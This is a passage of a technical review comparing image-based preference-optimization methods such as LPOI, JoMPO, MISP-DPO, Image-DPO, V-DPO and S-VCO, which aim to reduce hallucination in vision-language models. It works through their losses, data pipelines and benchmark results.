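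The amount of distortion made very little difference. With 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the pixels covered, the 7B model's AMBER hallucination rate stayed between 11.6% and 12.5%. The 13B results for 10% and 70% are identical on every measure, so at least one of those rows is probably wrong. The weight of the image loss mattered much more. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the 7B model's AMBER rate to 9.3%, but coverage fell to 43.5%, repetition rose to 20.8% and the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate rose from 45% to 59%.

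If nearly intact and heavily speckled images work equally well, the loss probably doesn't train the model to check particular details. It may mainly make the model more cautious, which would fit the lower coverage.

### LPOI: a series from complete to masked

A single altered image shows the model only one degree of alteration. *LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) uses a series of images in which one object gradually disappears, and trains the model on their order.

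Grounding DINO first detects the objects in the photograph. LPOI looks for an object named in the first sentence of the preferred answer, then for one in the question, and then for one in the rest of the answer. It can also pick a detected object that the text doesn't mention. It covers the whole box around the chosen object and highlights the area with a red circle.

Idefics2-8B, an open vision-language model, then checks whether the original answer still holds for the masked image. If it finds that the answer holds, LPOI tries another object. This check, which PEA-DPO and AdaViP lack, directly guards against mislabelled pairs. It depends on Idefics2-8B detecting that something is missing, but that model can also guess the missing content from its surroundings.

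With a list of L images, the k-th image has a share (k − 1)/(L − 1) of the box covered, starting from the side nearest the edge of the photograph. A list of five covers 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the mug. If S_k is β times the answer's log-ratio given image k, the listwise loss is

$$L_{\text{list}} = -\log \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{L} e^{S_j}}$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model applied to a full ranking. The first factor is the probability of choosing the complete image from all five. The second is the probability of choosing the 25% image from the remaining four, and so on. With a list of two, the formula reduces to the ordinary image preference loss. LPOI adds this listwise loss to the ordinary DPO loss and mDPO's anchor term.

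### What the order teaches

At the first training step, all the S_k are zero, and the derivative of the loss determines how strongly training pushes the answer's probability up or down for each image. For a single pair, the pushes would be +0.50 and −0.50 in the same units.

| Share of the box covered | Push at the first step |
|---|---|
| 0% | +0.80 |
| 25% | +0.55 |
| 50% | +0.22 |
| 75% | −0.28 |
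| 100% | −1.28 |

At first, the answer becomes more likely even when half the mug is covered. This is sensible because half a red mug still supports "The mug is red". An ordinary pair would treat the half-covered image as a complete negative.

The ranking loss still trains the model to give the answer a lower probability as more of the object is masked, even when the answer stays equally true. A red mug with a quarter of its surface hidden is just as red, yet the loss favors a lower probability for that answer than with the full view. The graded order fits better when masking removes the evidence gradually, as when it covers the word "Monday" letter by letter.

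The pushes also add up to about three times those of a single pair, so LPOI shows more images than mDPO does and also gives them more weight relative to the answer losses.

### What LPOI's longer lists add

Pesaran zadeh and colleagues trained three models with DPO, mDPO and LPOI on the same data, 10,000 preference examples selected as for mDPO.

| Model and measure | Before | DPO | mDPO | LPOI |
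|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench, response level | 49.7% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER hallucination rate | 31.9% | 33.7% | 27.5% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, Object HalBench, response level | 44.3% | 38.3% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, AMBER hallucination rate | 30.2% | 31.8% | 25.0% | 22.3% |
| Idefics2-8B, Object HalBench, response level | 6.3% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
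| Idefics2-8B, AMBER hallucination rate | 7.6% | 8.1% | 6.2% | 5.7% |

LPOI beat mDPO in every row, and its coverage was within about one point of mDPO's. The clearest gain was nine points, for LLaVA-1.5-13B on Object HalBench. On MMHal-Bench, the two LLaVA models had the same hallucination rates with LPOI as with mDPO, 59% and 57%.

These comparisons change three things at once, because LPOI targets an object, checks the result and uses a list. The experiment on list size comes closer to isolating the effect of the extra images. For Idefics2-8B, lists of three, four and five gave response-level rates of 7.3%, 6.7% and 5.3% on Object HalBench. But the full range is about six of 300 descriptions, and the untrained model was already at 6.3%. The MMHal-Bench rate was 36% for all three list sizes. The experiment didn't include a list of two, so it doesn't show whether a series works better than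 a single, fully masked image.

More images also take more computation, since the model must process the answer with each one. In a test that gave each method 20 hours on the same graphics card, Idefics2-8B reached a response-level rate of 5.3% with LPOI, 8.7% with mDPO and 6.0% with DPO. The extra computation therefore doesn't explain LPOI's lead over mDPO, although its lead over DPO is only about two descriptions.

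Training on the image series also depends on the answer pairs. When Pesaran zadeh and colleagues removed the DPO loss, which compares the paired answers, Idefics2-8B performed about the same as before training. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 44%, compared with 43% before training. With all three losses and the same smaller training set, the rate was 40%.

In a separate test, the red circle lowered that rate from 40% to 35% and changed the other measures only slightly. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues added the circle because a model can sometimes infer a hidden object from its surroundings. They support this choice with maps showing more attention on the circled area, but the maps come from ResNet-50, an image classifier, not from the model they trained. If the circle appears only on altered images, it gives the model another shortcut.

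### JoMPO: the right image, no image and the wrong image

*Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment* (JoMPO; Kim and Yoon, 2026) ranks three image conditions that differ in kind rather than degree. It trains the model to give an answer the highest probability with the matching image, a lower probability with no image, and the lowest with a mismatched image. It uses the same listwise loss as LPOI, with three entries.

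The order is reasonable when the wrong image contradicts the answer. A photograph of a blue mug is evidence against "The mug is red", while the absence of a photograph isn't evidence either way. The order would make less sense for a masked mug, because the mask only hides the evidence.

Kim and Yoon find their mismatched images among real photographs. They searched about 17 million images for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2, an image model trained without text. CLIP scores such pairs as nearly identical, but they differ in a visible detail, such as the direction a butterfly faces. They are also a reason for caution about PEA-DPO's selection rule, since they show how much detail CLIP can fail to capture. For each of about 5,000 pairs, GPT-4o wrote one question and a separate answer for each image, and JoMPO trains in both directions.

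Kim and Yoon compared three ways of training LLaVA-1.5-7B on these data. On Object HalBench, the response-level hallucination rate was 28.3% with DPO, 26.0% with DPO and cropped images, and 12.3% with JoMPO. On AMBER, the hallucination rates were 26.8%, 23.0% and 20.8%. For the 13B model, JoMPO also did far better on Object HalBench, but its AMBER rate of 24.1% was no better than the 23.4% for DPO with cropped images.

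The ranking accounts for only part of these gains. Without it, the 7B model's AMBER rate rose from 20.8% to 24.0%, and its MMHal-Bench rate rose from 43% to 47%, or about four questions. Removing the no-image condition as well gave 23.7% and 49%. The no-image condition therefore seems to help little by itself, and most of JoMPO's lead on Object HalBench may come from the real image pairs and training in both directions.

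JoMPO also lowered the AMBER hallucination rate of Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model, from 54.5% to 23.5%. Coverage fell too, from 72.1% to 62.0%, so the model was describing less.

### MISP-DPO: several different photographs

*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* introduces MISP-DPO, which also retrieves its images instead of making them. For each training example, it takes three photographs from COCO and uses them all as rejected images. The photographs are meant to vary, so one might show the wrong object, another the wrong color and a third the wrong setting.

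For the original image and each candidate, MISP-DPO multiplies every entry of the image's CLIP vector by every entry of the question's, then subtracts the candidate's result from the original's. A sparse autoencoder compresses this difference into a few active features and produces an approximate reconstruction from them. Candidates score highly if the autoencoder reconstructs their difference poorly or if their features are strongly active. MISP-DPO then picks images one at a time, with a bonus for those whose features differ from those of the images already chosen.

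The question influences this choice less than the design suggests. The original and every candidate are paired with the same question, so each difference is the difference between two image vectors, multiplied by the same question vector. The autoencoder may still respond differently to different questions, but the selection never uses the answer.

The loss compares the original with all N rejected images together. If r is the reward of the answer given the original and r_i its reward given rejected image i, the underlying loss is

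$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\log\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

This loss has the same form as AdaViP's, but all the rejected options are images. Unlike LPOI, it does not rank them. MISP-DPO also includes a correction for the probability of sampling each image, although its selection procedure is not random.

One control used the same kind of loss with three random COCO photographs. The table shows hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench, where one answer changes the rate by about one percentage point.

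| Model | Before | DPO | Three random photographs | MISP-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.1% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.3% | 18.8% | 16.7% | 13.5% |

Random photographs added little to ordinary DPO and may have hurt Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A random photograph rarely supports the original answer, so mislabelling is uncommon, but the two images differ so much that the model can tell them apart without using details. Careful selection lowered the hallucination rate by a further three to five points but raised accuracy on HallusionBench, another hallucination test, by only 0.5 to 1.6 points over random selection.

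MISP-DPO also tested different numbers of photographs, starting from one. Performance peaked at three, and HallusionBench results fell with five. The paper attributes this to redundant or poor images. Mislabelling could also contribute, because a larger set is more likely to include a photograph that fits the answer. If each photograph has a 5% chance of fitting, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three and 23% with five. The loss would then tend to push the mislabelled photograph down most strongly, as AdaViP's does.

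## Blurring, pixelating and editing with diffusion models: Image-DPO and V-DPO

A developer can use a diffusion model to change one object in a photograph and keep the rest, whereas a retrieved photograph usually differs from the original in many ways. *V-DPO* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) used such edits to put surprising objects into ordinary photographs. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combined edits with two cruder alterations, Gaussian blur and pixelation, in a method called Image-DPO.

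### What blur and pixelation leave in the picture

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance d gets a weight proportional to e^(−d²/(2s²)), so a larger s spreads the average over a wider area. Pixelation divides the picture into square blocks and fills each block with a single color, usually the block's average. Both operations remove fine detail and keep large areas of color, without adding random grain as noise does.

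For LLaVA-1.5, Luo and colleagues used a blur kernel (the window for the average) of 80 pixels and blocks of 64 pixels. For Cambrian-8B, another open model, they used a kernel of 40 pixels and blocks of 32. They don't give s, but OpenCV, a widely used image library, sets it by default to about 12 pixels for a kernel of 80.

Suppose the photograph of the desk is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, and the mug is 60 pixels wide. After blurring, a red smudge is still visible to the left of a larger grey one. After pixelation, the picture has about 80 squares, and the mug's red has mixed with the desk's brown in a few of them. A viewer may still see that something on the left is reddish, but can hardly tell that it is a mug. The word "Monday" is no longer legible in either version.

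Blur and pixelation therefore weaken the evidence for an answer without contradicting it. They also give the model obvious shortcuts. For example, pixelation creates a regular grid of straight edges, which the model can detect anywhere in the picture without looking for the mug.

### How Image-DPO produces its training data

The model in training does most of the work, with no examples written by people:

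1. The model receives a photograph from an existing dataset such as COCO or Visual Genome and proposes ways to change it. For each proposal, it chooses a tool and writes an instruction.
2. The tool makes a new image. Stable Diffusion XL generates one from a text description alone. InstructPix2Pix edits the photograph according to an instruction. Grounded-SAM finds one object and changes it.
3. The model receives the new image, along with the instruction behind it, and writes questions and answers.
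4. The model then assesses the quality of its own answers.
5. Luo and colleagues pair each image with an altered version and keep the question and answer fixed.

This process produced 800,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5 and 400,000 for Cambrian-8B. mDPO used only 10,000 preference examples.

Blur and pixelation apply to images from all three tools, but the semantic edits come only from Grounded-SAM. In one example, the model proposes adding a headset to a photograph of a chef, Grounded-SAM paints it in, and the model then writes a question about the headset's purpose. The answer describes the edited picture, which suggests that the edited picture is the preferred image and the original photograph is the rejected one. Luo and colleagues' main text is less clear because it describes all three alterations as corruptions of the preferred image.

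Many of the questions are poorly suited to the image preference loss. One is about the purpose of a motorcycle's kickstand, and the answer is that it keeps a parked motorcycle upright. This is true whatever the picture shows, so blurring the image creates a mislabelled pair. Other questions are about mood or symbolism, and their answers are a paragraph of interpretation. The question about the headset already mentions the headset, so the model can write most of the answer without using the image.

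### The theoretical argument for the loss

Luo and colleagues also offer a proof in support of the image preference loss. The proof is relevant to Liu and colleagues' objection that this loss does not follow from DPO's derivation.

That derivation assigns a reward r(m,q,y) to each answer and finds the model that earns the highest average reward without drifting too far from the reference model. If π* is that model, then

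$$r(m,q,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|m,q)} + \beta\log Z(m,q)$$

Z is the partition function, a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Ordinary DPO compares two answers to the same question about the same image, so Z is the same for both answers and cancels, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains for text. The image loss compares two images, and Z generally differs between them. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for cancelling it anyway.

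Luo and colleagues keep both partition functions and derive a bound. Let z be β times the difference between the two log-ratios, as before, and let c be β log Z(m,q) − β log Z(m',q). The exact loss is −log σ(z + c). Because −log σ is a convex function,

$$-\log\sigma(z+c) \le -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(2z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(2c)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The other term on the right is half the image preference loss with β doubled, so reducing that loss reduces an upper bound on the exact loss.

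The inequality is correct, but the paper's proposition drops the factor of one half and the last term, and states that the image loss itself is an upper bound. This is false in general. With z = 3 and c = −3, the exact loss is 0.693 and the image loss with doubled β is 0.002. The full bound is 3.00, which holds but is very loose, so lowering it doesn't guarantee that the exact loss falls.

The proposition is also misstated as a bound on the reinforcement learning objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty for drift. The proof instead bounds the loss for fitting preferences. The printed formula for the image loss lacks the logarithms that appear in the proof, presumably because of a typing error.

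Ignoring c changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. The exact loss weights the gradient by σ(−z − c) instead of σ(−z). Z is larger when the reference model tends to give high-reward answers, which should happen more often with a sharp picture than with a blurred one. In that case c is positive, and the exact loss gives the pair less weight. At the first training step, for example, c = 3 gives a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5. The image loss may therefore put too much weight on pairs with badly degraded images.

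The proof also assumes that the answer deserves a higher reward with the preferred image, which is false for mislabelled pairs.

### ViLP, a benchmark of surprising images

Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called ViLP to measure how much a model relies on "visual language priors", the expectations it has learned from its training data. ViLP has 300 questions with three generated images each. One question begins with the hint that a soccer ball is typically a sphere, then asks for the shape of the ball in the picture. The ball is a sphere in one image, a cube in another and a torus in the third.

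The model must answer in one word. The main score is its accuracy on the 600 surprising images, with or without the hint. Luo and colleagues report accuracy on the 300 expected images separately.

People scored 98.3% on the surprising images with the hint. Among the commercial models of the time, GPT-4o scored 66.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 70.0%. When GPT-4o received only the text, it answered 92.3% of the expected cases correctly and none of the surprising ones, so the surprising answers depend on the picture.

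Luo and colleagues also blurred, pixelated and resized the benchmark images. Accuracy on the surprising images fell rapidly as the alterations became more severe, so they remove the evidence for short answers about shapes and objects. Accuracy on the expected images stayed near 50%, and GPT-4o did worse on them with a degraded picture than with none. Training against blurred images is therefore different from training against missing ones.

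### What Image-DPO changed

The ViLP rows in the table show accuracy on the surprising images. The NaturalBench row shows that benchmark's strictest score, which requires correct answers to two questions about each of two photographs.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before and after | LLaVA-1.5-13B, before and after | Cambrian-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLP with hint | 29.7% → 34.2% | 35.3% → 38.2% | 8.7% → 20.8% |
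| ViLP without hint | 37.7% → 39.3% | 41.5% → 42.5% | 32.5% → 39.3% |
| NaturalBench | 12.7% → 14.2% | 14.8% → 17.2% | 19.4% → 20.0% |
| MM-Vet score | 31.1 → 32.3 | 36.1 → 37.5 | 51.4 → 51.7 |
| CHAIR, response level | 49.1% → 45.0% | 48.3% → 42.6% | 14.5% → 11.4% |
| CHAIR, mention level | 14.8% → 12.3% | 14.1% → 11.6% | 4.7% → 4.4% |

Every measure improved, but mostly by a small amount. The 7B model answered 27 more of the 600 surprising cases correctly with the hint, but only 10 more without it. The 13B model answered 17 more correctly with the hint and 6 more without it. Image-DPO uses the image loss alone, without answer pairs or an anchor. In ablations of MFPO and LPOI, the image loss helped less alone than when combined with answer pairs.

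Cambrian-8B's much larger gain of 12 points with the hint may come partly from shorter answers. Before training, 62.5% of its answers broke the single-word rule and counted as wrong. In the conference version of their paper, Luo and colleagues checked these answers with GPT and found that nearly half were correct in substance. They give no such breakdown for the trained model.

Luo and colleagues also compared Image-DPO with other preference methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. HA-DPO, an earlier method that trains on answer pairs, came closest on ViLP with the hint, scoring 33.0%. Image-DPO gave seven more correct answers out of 600.

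### Is it the loss or the images?

Image-DPO changes both the loss and the training images, so either could explain the improvement. Luo and colleagues tested this with Text-DPO, a version of ordinary DPO. It uses the same process to generate images and questions, but the model writes a better and a worse answer for each image and learns to prefer the better one.

Another control applied Image-DPO's alterations to the Text-DPO images and trained the model to prefer the better answer given the altered image. Training used the same kinds of blurred, pixelated and edited images as Image-DPO, but the loss never compared two images.

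| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | ViLP with hint | ViLP without hint | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 37.7% | 31.1 |
| Text-DPO | 31.3% | 37.8% | not given |
| Text-DPO on altered images | 31.0% | 37.5% | 30.3 |
| Image-DPO without generated images | 31.2% | 38.0% | 31.4 |
| Image-DPO | 34.2% | 39.3% | 32.3 |

The altered images barely changed Text-DPO's result. Image-DPO beat the control by about 19 answers out of 600 with the hint and 11 without it. Training on altered images is therefore not enough to produce the gain, which supports Luo and colleagues' view that the loss matters.

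However, if blur hides the evidence in this control, Text-DPO still rewards the model for preferring one answer, which may teach it to guess from the text. Altered images might therefore look more useful in a fairer comparison.

Some of the gain could also come from extra training on the answers rather than from the comparison between images. The image loss raises the probability of each generated answer given its sharp image, much as ordinary fine-tuning would. Luo and colleagues don't report a run that only fine-tunes the model on the same questions and answers.

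The variety of images also matters. When Luo and colleagues left out the generated images and trained only on photographs from the source datasets, the gain on ViLP with the hint shrank from 4.5 points to 1.5. The response-level hallucination rate was 47% instead of 45%, so about half of the improvement in that rate remained. ViLP's images are also generated, and a model trained on generated images may be more used to how they look. The photograph-only run probably also lacked semantic edits, which depend on Grounded-SAM.

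Luo and colleagues publish no ablation by type of alteration. They mention only that the larger blur kernel worked better for LLaVA. It is therefore unclear from their results whether the semantic edits helped more than blurring or pixelation, or helped at all.

### V-DPO: replacing a cake with a pile of rocks

V-DPO appeared in November 2024, shortly before the first version of Image-DPO, and is now mainly of historical interest. Xie and colleagues wanted pictures for which the usual guess about what they show is wrong. In their example, a man and a woman are cutting a cake, and a diffusion model replaces the cake with a pile of rocks.

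A vision-language model first describes the photograph and gives the position of each object. ChatGPT proposes an unexpected replacement for one object and explains why it would be surprising. A diffusion model then inpaints that object's region with the replacement. A language model updates the caption and writes a question with different answers for the two images, such as "What are the man and the woman cutting using the kitchen knife?"

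V-DPO uses the edited picture as the preferred image, as Image-DPO seems to do with its semantic edits. The answer "A pile of rocks" should be more likely given the edited picture than given the original photograph. The question's wording favors "A cake", so a model can hardly guess "A pile of rocks" without using the picture. V-DPO also makes answer pairs from the same material, in which "A pile of rocks" is preferred over "A cake" for the edited picture.

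Xie and colleagues filter the edits with CLIPScore, a measure based on CLIP similarity. They keep an edited image only if it matches its intended caption better than it matches similar captions, and better than similar images match that caption. The preferred image-caption pair must also score at least 1.5 times as high as the rejected pair. For instance, if the caption about rocks scores 0.30 with the edited picture, it may score at most 0.20 with the photograph of the cake.

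### How the vision-guided loss works

V-DPO also changes the training objective. It adds a reward for answers that depend on the image:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(m,q,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big[\pi(y|m,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|m,q)\big] + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big[\pi(y|m,q)\,\|\,\pi(y|q)\big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The β term keeps the model close to the reference, as in DPO. The α term favors a model whose answers with the image differ from its answers without it. Xie and colleagues obtain the answers without an image by replacing the visual input with zeros.

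From this objective they derive a score for each combination of image and answer:

$$S(m,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|m,q)} - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y|q)}$$

The loss is −log σ(β[S_w − S_l]), where w and l stand for the preferred and rejected combinations. The derivation is approximate because the modified probabilities no longer add up to one.

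Xie and colleagues block the gradient through the second term, so its minus sign does not penalise the use of the image. The term only changes how much weight a pair gets. Suppose the image raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 20 more than that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1 and α/β = 0.25, the weight at the first step is 0.62 instead of 0.50. If the image favoured the rejected answer by the same amount, the weight would be 0.38. V-DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs where the image already favours the preferred answer.

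In an image pair, both sides have the same question and answer, so the probability without an image cancels. The second term then depends only on how well the model already separates the two images. It gives more weight to pairs with a large gap in the right direction and less to pairs the model gets wrong. Pairs the model has learned therefore keep affecting training for longer, but this is not obviously the best way to teach distinctions the model has missed.

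### Image pairs compared with answer pairs

Xie and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 of their synthetic pairs, a mixture of image pairs and answer pairs. For comparison, they used 5,000 answer pairs from RLHF-V, the dataset of human corrections. The HallusionBench column gives accuracy per question, which requires the model to answer the same question correctly for different images.

| Data and loss | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | AMBER yes-or-no F1 | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | HallusionBench |
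|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.4% | 51.0% | 74.7 | 62% | 13.2% |
| Synthetic pairs, DPO | 33.6% | 50.2% | 83.1 | 59% | 22.0% |
| Synthetic pairs, V-DPO | 30.8% | 49.1% | 83.5 | 53% | 22.2% |
| RLHF-V, DPO | 27.3% | 49.7% | 80.9 | 60% | 16.7% |
| RLHF-V, V-DPO | 27.3% | 49.7% | 81.6 | 56% | 17.4% |

The synthetic data helped more with direct questions, while the human corrections helped more with descriptions. This is consistent with what the datasets contain, since the synthetic set is mostly short questions and answers and RLHF-V is mostly corrected descriptions. On HallusionBench, the choice of data changed the score by about five points, while the choice of loss changed it by less than one.

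Xie and colleagues suggest that image pairs explain the gain on HallusionBench, but they didn't benchmark a model trained only on image pairs. Their only separate figures for image pairs show that the gap in the answer's log-probability between the two images grew by 9.4 with DPO and by 11.0 with V-DPO. This means the model learned to tell the images apart, but not necessarily that it hallucinated less.

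The same analysis gives little support for the vision-guided loss on answer pairs. V-DPO shifted the image-based part of the preference by 11.1, while DPO shifted it by 11.3. V-DPO shifted the text-only preference less, though, by 6.4 compared with 7.6 for DPO.

On the newer LLaVA-1.6-7B, the synthetic data lowered the AMBER hallucination rate only slightly, from 47.8% to 47.5% with DPO and 46.6% with V-DPO. The vision-guided loss made a larger difference with the RLHF-V data, where the rate was 46.3% with DPO and 42.3% with V-DPO.

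Luo and colleagues later trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with V-DPO's data and code and tested it on ViLP. Its score went from 29.7% to 29.5% with the hint and from 37.7% to 37.8% without it. The result is disappointing because V-DPO trains on surprising pictures and ViLP tests models on the same kind. However, V-DPO used 5,000 pairs and Image-DPO used 800,000, so we can't infer much about the quality of the pairs by comparing the two.

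### When an edit goes wrong

Unlike blur and pixelation, a semantic edit can make an image contradict the answer while keeping every object sharp. For example, a diffusion model can repaint a red mug blue. But the model may make the wrong change, whereas the effect of blur is predictable.

The editor may fail to change the red mug's colour. The picture still looks normal, so there is no sign that the edit failed, and the pair is mislabelled. The model can then tell the two images apart only by small traces of the editing process.

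A failed edit does a different kind of harm when the model writes the answer after the edit, as in Image-DPO. If Grounded-SAM fails to add the headset, the model may still write about one, because it receives the editing instruction along with the picture. Training then raises the probability of a hallucination given the preferred image. Image-DPO's quality check might catch this, but the same model performs the check, and a model that relies more on text than on pictures could repeat its mistake.

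An editor can also change too much of the image. InstructPix2Pix works on the whole picture, so an instruction about the mug may also alter the lighting or the laptop. The edit makes the answer false, as intended, but the model can tell the two images apart by their overall appearance rather than by the mug. Inpainting reduces this risk because it repaints only a selected region, although the new object may not match the lighting and texture around it.

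Even a perfect edit can leave the answer true if it changes the wrong object. This can happen in Image-DPO because the model may write a question about any part of the edited picture. Its rule that the edit must cover more than 10% of the image ensures that the change is visible, but the change may still not affect the answer. The rule also excludes most edits to small objects. For example, recoloring a mug that covers 4% of the photograph would make a good hard negative, but the rule would exclude it.

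V-DPO has better protection, because its question must have different answers for the two captions. V-DPO then uses CLIPScore to check whether the edited picture matches the new caption, which should catch most silent failures. CLIPScore is less reliable for fine details, as JoMPO's image pairs show, and it doesn't test whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic pipeline introduces noise and bias. Neither they nor Luo and colleagues report how often the edits failed, so the share of mislabelled pairs in both training sets is unknown.

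## Altered images with their own correct answer: S-VCO and IC-VCO

When an editor turns the red mug blue, the new image has its own correct answer, "The blue mug is to the left of the laptop." The image preference loss doesn't use that answer. It uses the edited image only as the wrong image for the original answer. Two later methods, S-VCO (2025) and IC-VCO (2026), train on both images and both answers. Neither image in such a symmetric pair is worse, because each answer is right for one image and wrong for the other.

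### Do models reject damaged images without checking the answer?

In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that the cropped and noised images used in earlier methods have no definite relation to the answer. The model can therefore learn to reject any image that looks damaged, without comparing it with the text.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), an image recognition paper on the traces that JPEG compression leaves in photographs, cites evidence that neural networks tend to rely on simple cues rather than more informative ones that are harder to learn. Blur and noise are simple cues.

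Wu and colleagues' own evidence comes from an experiment on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds a text. For 1,000 pairs of contrasting images, they measured a model's perplexity for a caption given the matching image, the contradicting image and no image. Perplexity was lowest with no image and highest with the matching image, even though the matching image should make the caption easiest to predict.

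This suggests that the model used the images poorly, but it doesn't show that training on crops teaches a shortcut, because the model hadn't been trained on crops. The type of image may also have affected the result. Many contradicting images in that collection were generated from a short caption, while the originals are ordinary photographs with many details the caption leaves out. A model could reasonably favor a different description for the more detailed picture.

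Wu and colleagues do not report directly testing whether a model trained on crops gives true statements a lower probability for any image that looks cropped.

### The four terms of the S-VCO loss

Let R(m,y) be the log-ratio of answer y given image m, and R(∅,y) its log-ratio when the model receives only the question. For the original image and its answer, S-VCO uses two terms:

$$L_{\text{attend}}(m,y) = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[R(m,y) - R(\varnothing,y)]\big)$$

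$$L_{\text{reject}}(m',y) = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[R(\varnothing,y) - R(m',y)]\big)$$

The first term trains the model to give "The red mug is to the left of the laptop" a higher probability with the original photograph than with no photograph, and the second trains it to give the same sentence a lower probability with the blue-mug image than with no photograph. JoMPO later used the same order of right image, no image and wrong image.

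S-VCO then exchanges the roles of the two images and adds the same terms for the other answer, y':

$$L_{\text{S-VCO}} = L_{\text{attend}}(m,y) + L_{\text{reject}}(m',y) + L_{\text{attend}}(m',y') + L_{\text{reject}}(m,y')$$

The no-image condition makes it harder to lower the loss only by rejecting the wrong image. Suppose the log-ratio of the first answer is −40 given the wrong image and zero given either the correct image or no image. With β = 0.1, which S-VCO also uses, the ordinary image preference loss is only 0.018, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. In S-VCO, the reject term is just as small, but the attend term is still at its starting value of 0.693.

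However, the model can also lower the attend term by making the answer less likely without an image. For example, log-ratios of 0 with the right image, −20 with no image and −40 with the wrong image reduce each term to 0.127, even though the answer has become no more likely given the right image. Unlike mDPO, S-VCO has no anchor to encourage the model to make it more likely.

### What the second answer adds

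Wu and colleagues added the second half of the loss because most of their contrasting images are synthetic. If the contrasting image were always rejected, the model could learn to reject the synthetic style.

The formula shows why this fails with symmetric pairs. Suppose the model lowers the log-ratio of every answer by k whenever an image looks synthetic. For the original answer this widens the gap in the right direction, but for the second answer it widens the gap in the wrong direction. With two ordinary image preference losses, one for each answer, the total is

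$$-\log\sigma(\beta k) - \log\sigma(-\beta k)$$

which is smallest when k is zero. With β = 0.1 and k = 20, the total rises from 1.39 to 2.25. The four-term S-VCO loss also can't fall below its starting value through a preference for one image style.

Symmetric pairs also help with long answers. The two statements about the mug share every word except "red" and "blue". One half of the loss raises the probability of the shared words given the original photograph and lowers it given the edited one, and the other half does the reverse. These effects largely cancel, so most of the remaining training signal comes from the color words. A one-sided loss would also lower the probability of "to the left of the laptop" given the edited photograph, even though the phrase is still true there.

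The model being trained can still use a combination of cues as a shortcut. If people wrote the captions for the photographs and a language model wrote those for the synthetic images, the model being trained could learn to match natural pictures with natural wording. The same problem arises if the synthetic images show unusual things and their captions sound implausible.

Failed edits also do more harm in a symmetric pair. If an edit meant to turn a red mug blue leaves it red, a one-sided loss makes the true word "red" less likely for that image. The symmetric loss does the same and makes the false word "blue" more likely.

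### Building MVC from older image collections

Wu and colleagues took the images for their training set, MVC ("minimal visual contrasts"), from two earlier collections in which each altered picture differs from its original in a specified way.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues built the larger one in *CounterCurate* (2024), from captioned photographs in which people had marked the objects with boxes. They mirrored photographs to swap left and right. To swap above and below, they exchanged the centers of two boxes and had GLIGEN, an image generator that accepts boxes as well as text, draw a new picture. They also used GLIGEN to change counts, for example by repainting one of four dogs as a fourth cat. To change objects or attributes, they had GPT-4V write an altered caption and DALL-E 3 generate an entirely new picture from it.

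Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) mostly used local edits in *FineCops-Ref*. They used PowerPaint, an inpainting model, to repaint the box around one object. They discarded pictures that a generated-image detector scored as too unnatural, and kept the one candidate out of ten that was most similar to the original, as measured by DINOv2.

| Type of change | Pairs in CounterCurate | Pairs in FineCops-Ref | Pairs in MVC |
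|---|---|---|---|
| Object or attribute | 54,128 | 6,015 | 7,189 |
| Count | 10,010 | 0 | 919 |
| Position | 56,711 | 1,555 | 3,041 |
| Total | 120,849 | 7,570 | 11,149 |

Wu and colleagues filtered these pairs with two image models, keeping a pair only if its similarity was above 0.7 under SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP, and below 0.5 under DINOv2. The first condition selects images that a vision-language model may confuse, because such models often use an encoder like SigLIP. The second removes pairs with too little visible difference, including many failed edits. Wu and colleagues did not filter mirrored photographs, but sampled them at random.

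The DINOv2 condition fits poorly with the word "minimal". If an editor recolors only the mug, the two photographs remain almost identical and will probably score well above 0.5, so the filter would discard them. A new DALL-E 3 picture of a blue mug on a different desk is more likely to pass. FineCops-Ref did the opposite and favored images with the highest DINOv2 similarity. Apart from the mirrored photographs, MVC may therefore contain many newly generated scenes and few small edits.

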